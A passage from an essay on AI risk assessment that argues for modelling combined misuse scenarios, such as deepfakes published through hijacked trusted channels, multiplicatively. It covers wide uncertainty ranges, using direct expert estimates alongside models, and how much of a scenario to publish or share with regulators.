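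Another worry is the number of combinations. The EU Code's four required risks can form six pairs, or 11 combinations including groups of three and four, and each could have dozens of scenarios. Assessors can quickly set most of them aside by checking the size of the missing term *ab*. If AI raises each of two factors by 10%, adding gives an increase of 20% and multiplying gives 21%, a difference too small to justify more analysis. The term matters when both increases are large, or when one is very large and the other is moderate.

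A company can also ask whether one part of an attack supplies something the other lacks. A hijacked channel gives a forgery an audience and a trusted name, so that combination easily meets the test. SaferAI similarly reduced a vast number of possible cyberattacks to nine by removing unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates. Adding two or three combined scenarios would let a company cover far more than it does now.

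The lack of data is a harder problem. Nobody knows how much AI has increased channel intrusions, and no experiment has tested a deepfake on a channel people really trust. An honest assessment would therefore use wide ranges. If AI multiplies intrusions by 1.2 to 5 and belief by 1 to 2, the combined effect would be 1.2 to 10 times the baseline, a range so wide that it would be of little use to a company making a release decision.

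It could still use the ranges to decide what to study. If researchers established that the figure for belief was 1.5, the total would lie between 1.8 and 7.5. If they instead established that the figure for intrusions was 3, the total would lie between 3 and 6, a much narrower range. With these invented inputs, better data on intrusions would be more useful than another experiment on belief. An assessor who leaves the combined attack out because the data are poor is still guessing, since leaving it out has the same effect on the total as entering zero.

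Experts might do better to estimate the total directly. Multiplying many uncertain factors can make a badly designed model look precise, and experts considering the whole problem may allow for things the formula omits, such as defenders' reactions. Halstead and Righetti sensibly used both methods. They studied worms, programs that spread by themselves and damage data, and asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful exploits that the worst worms need. Their risk model implied roughly $1–10 billion more in expected damage a year. Two direct estimates suggested that the risk would rise about three- to fivefold.

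That agreement is mildly reassuring, though the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and all of them had read an earlier version of the report. They disagreed much more about particular inputs, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm. The median expert also expected AI to reach the required ability in 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti already describe as conservative. For hijacked channels, a large gap between the model and the direct estimates would give the owner a reason to look for something the model had left out.

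The last objection is that a published scenario could give someone ideas, but the danger is small for most of what an assessment needs. Attackers have known since at least 2014 that they can publish lies through other people's channels, and the worksheet above doesn't explain how to break into those channels. The cyber team can reduce what it knows about the intrusion to a probability and a duration. The public version should leave out the method, the names of vulnerable stations and the wording of any especially effective messages.

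Outsiders can't check a probability if the details it is based on are secret. A company could give the full scenario to a regulator or an independent reviewer and publish the type of channel, the comparison without AI, the assumed time to correction, the range for the total and the name of the person responsible for it. Readers could then see whether the company had counted the audience.
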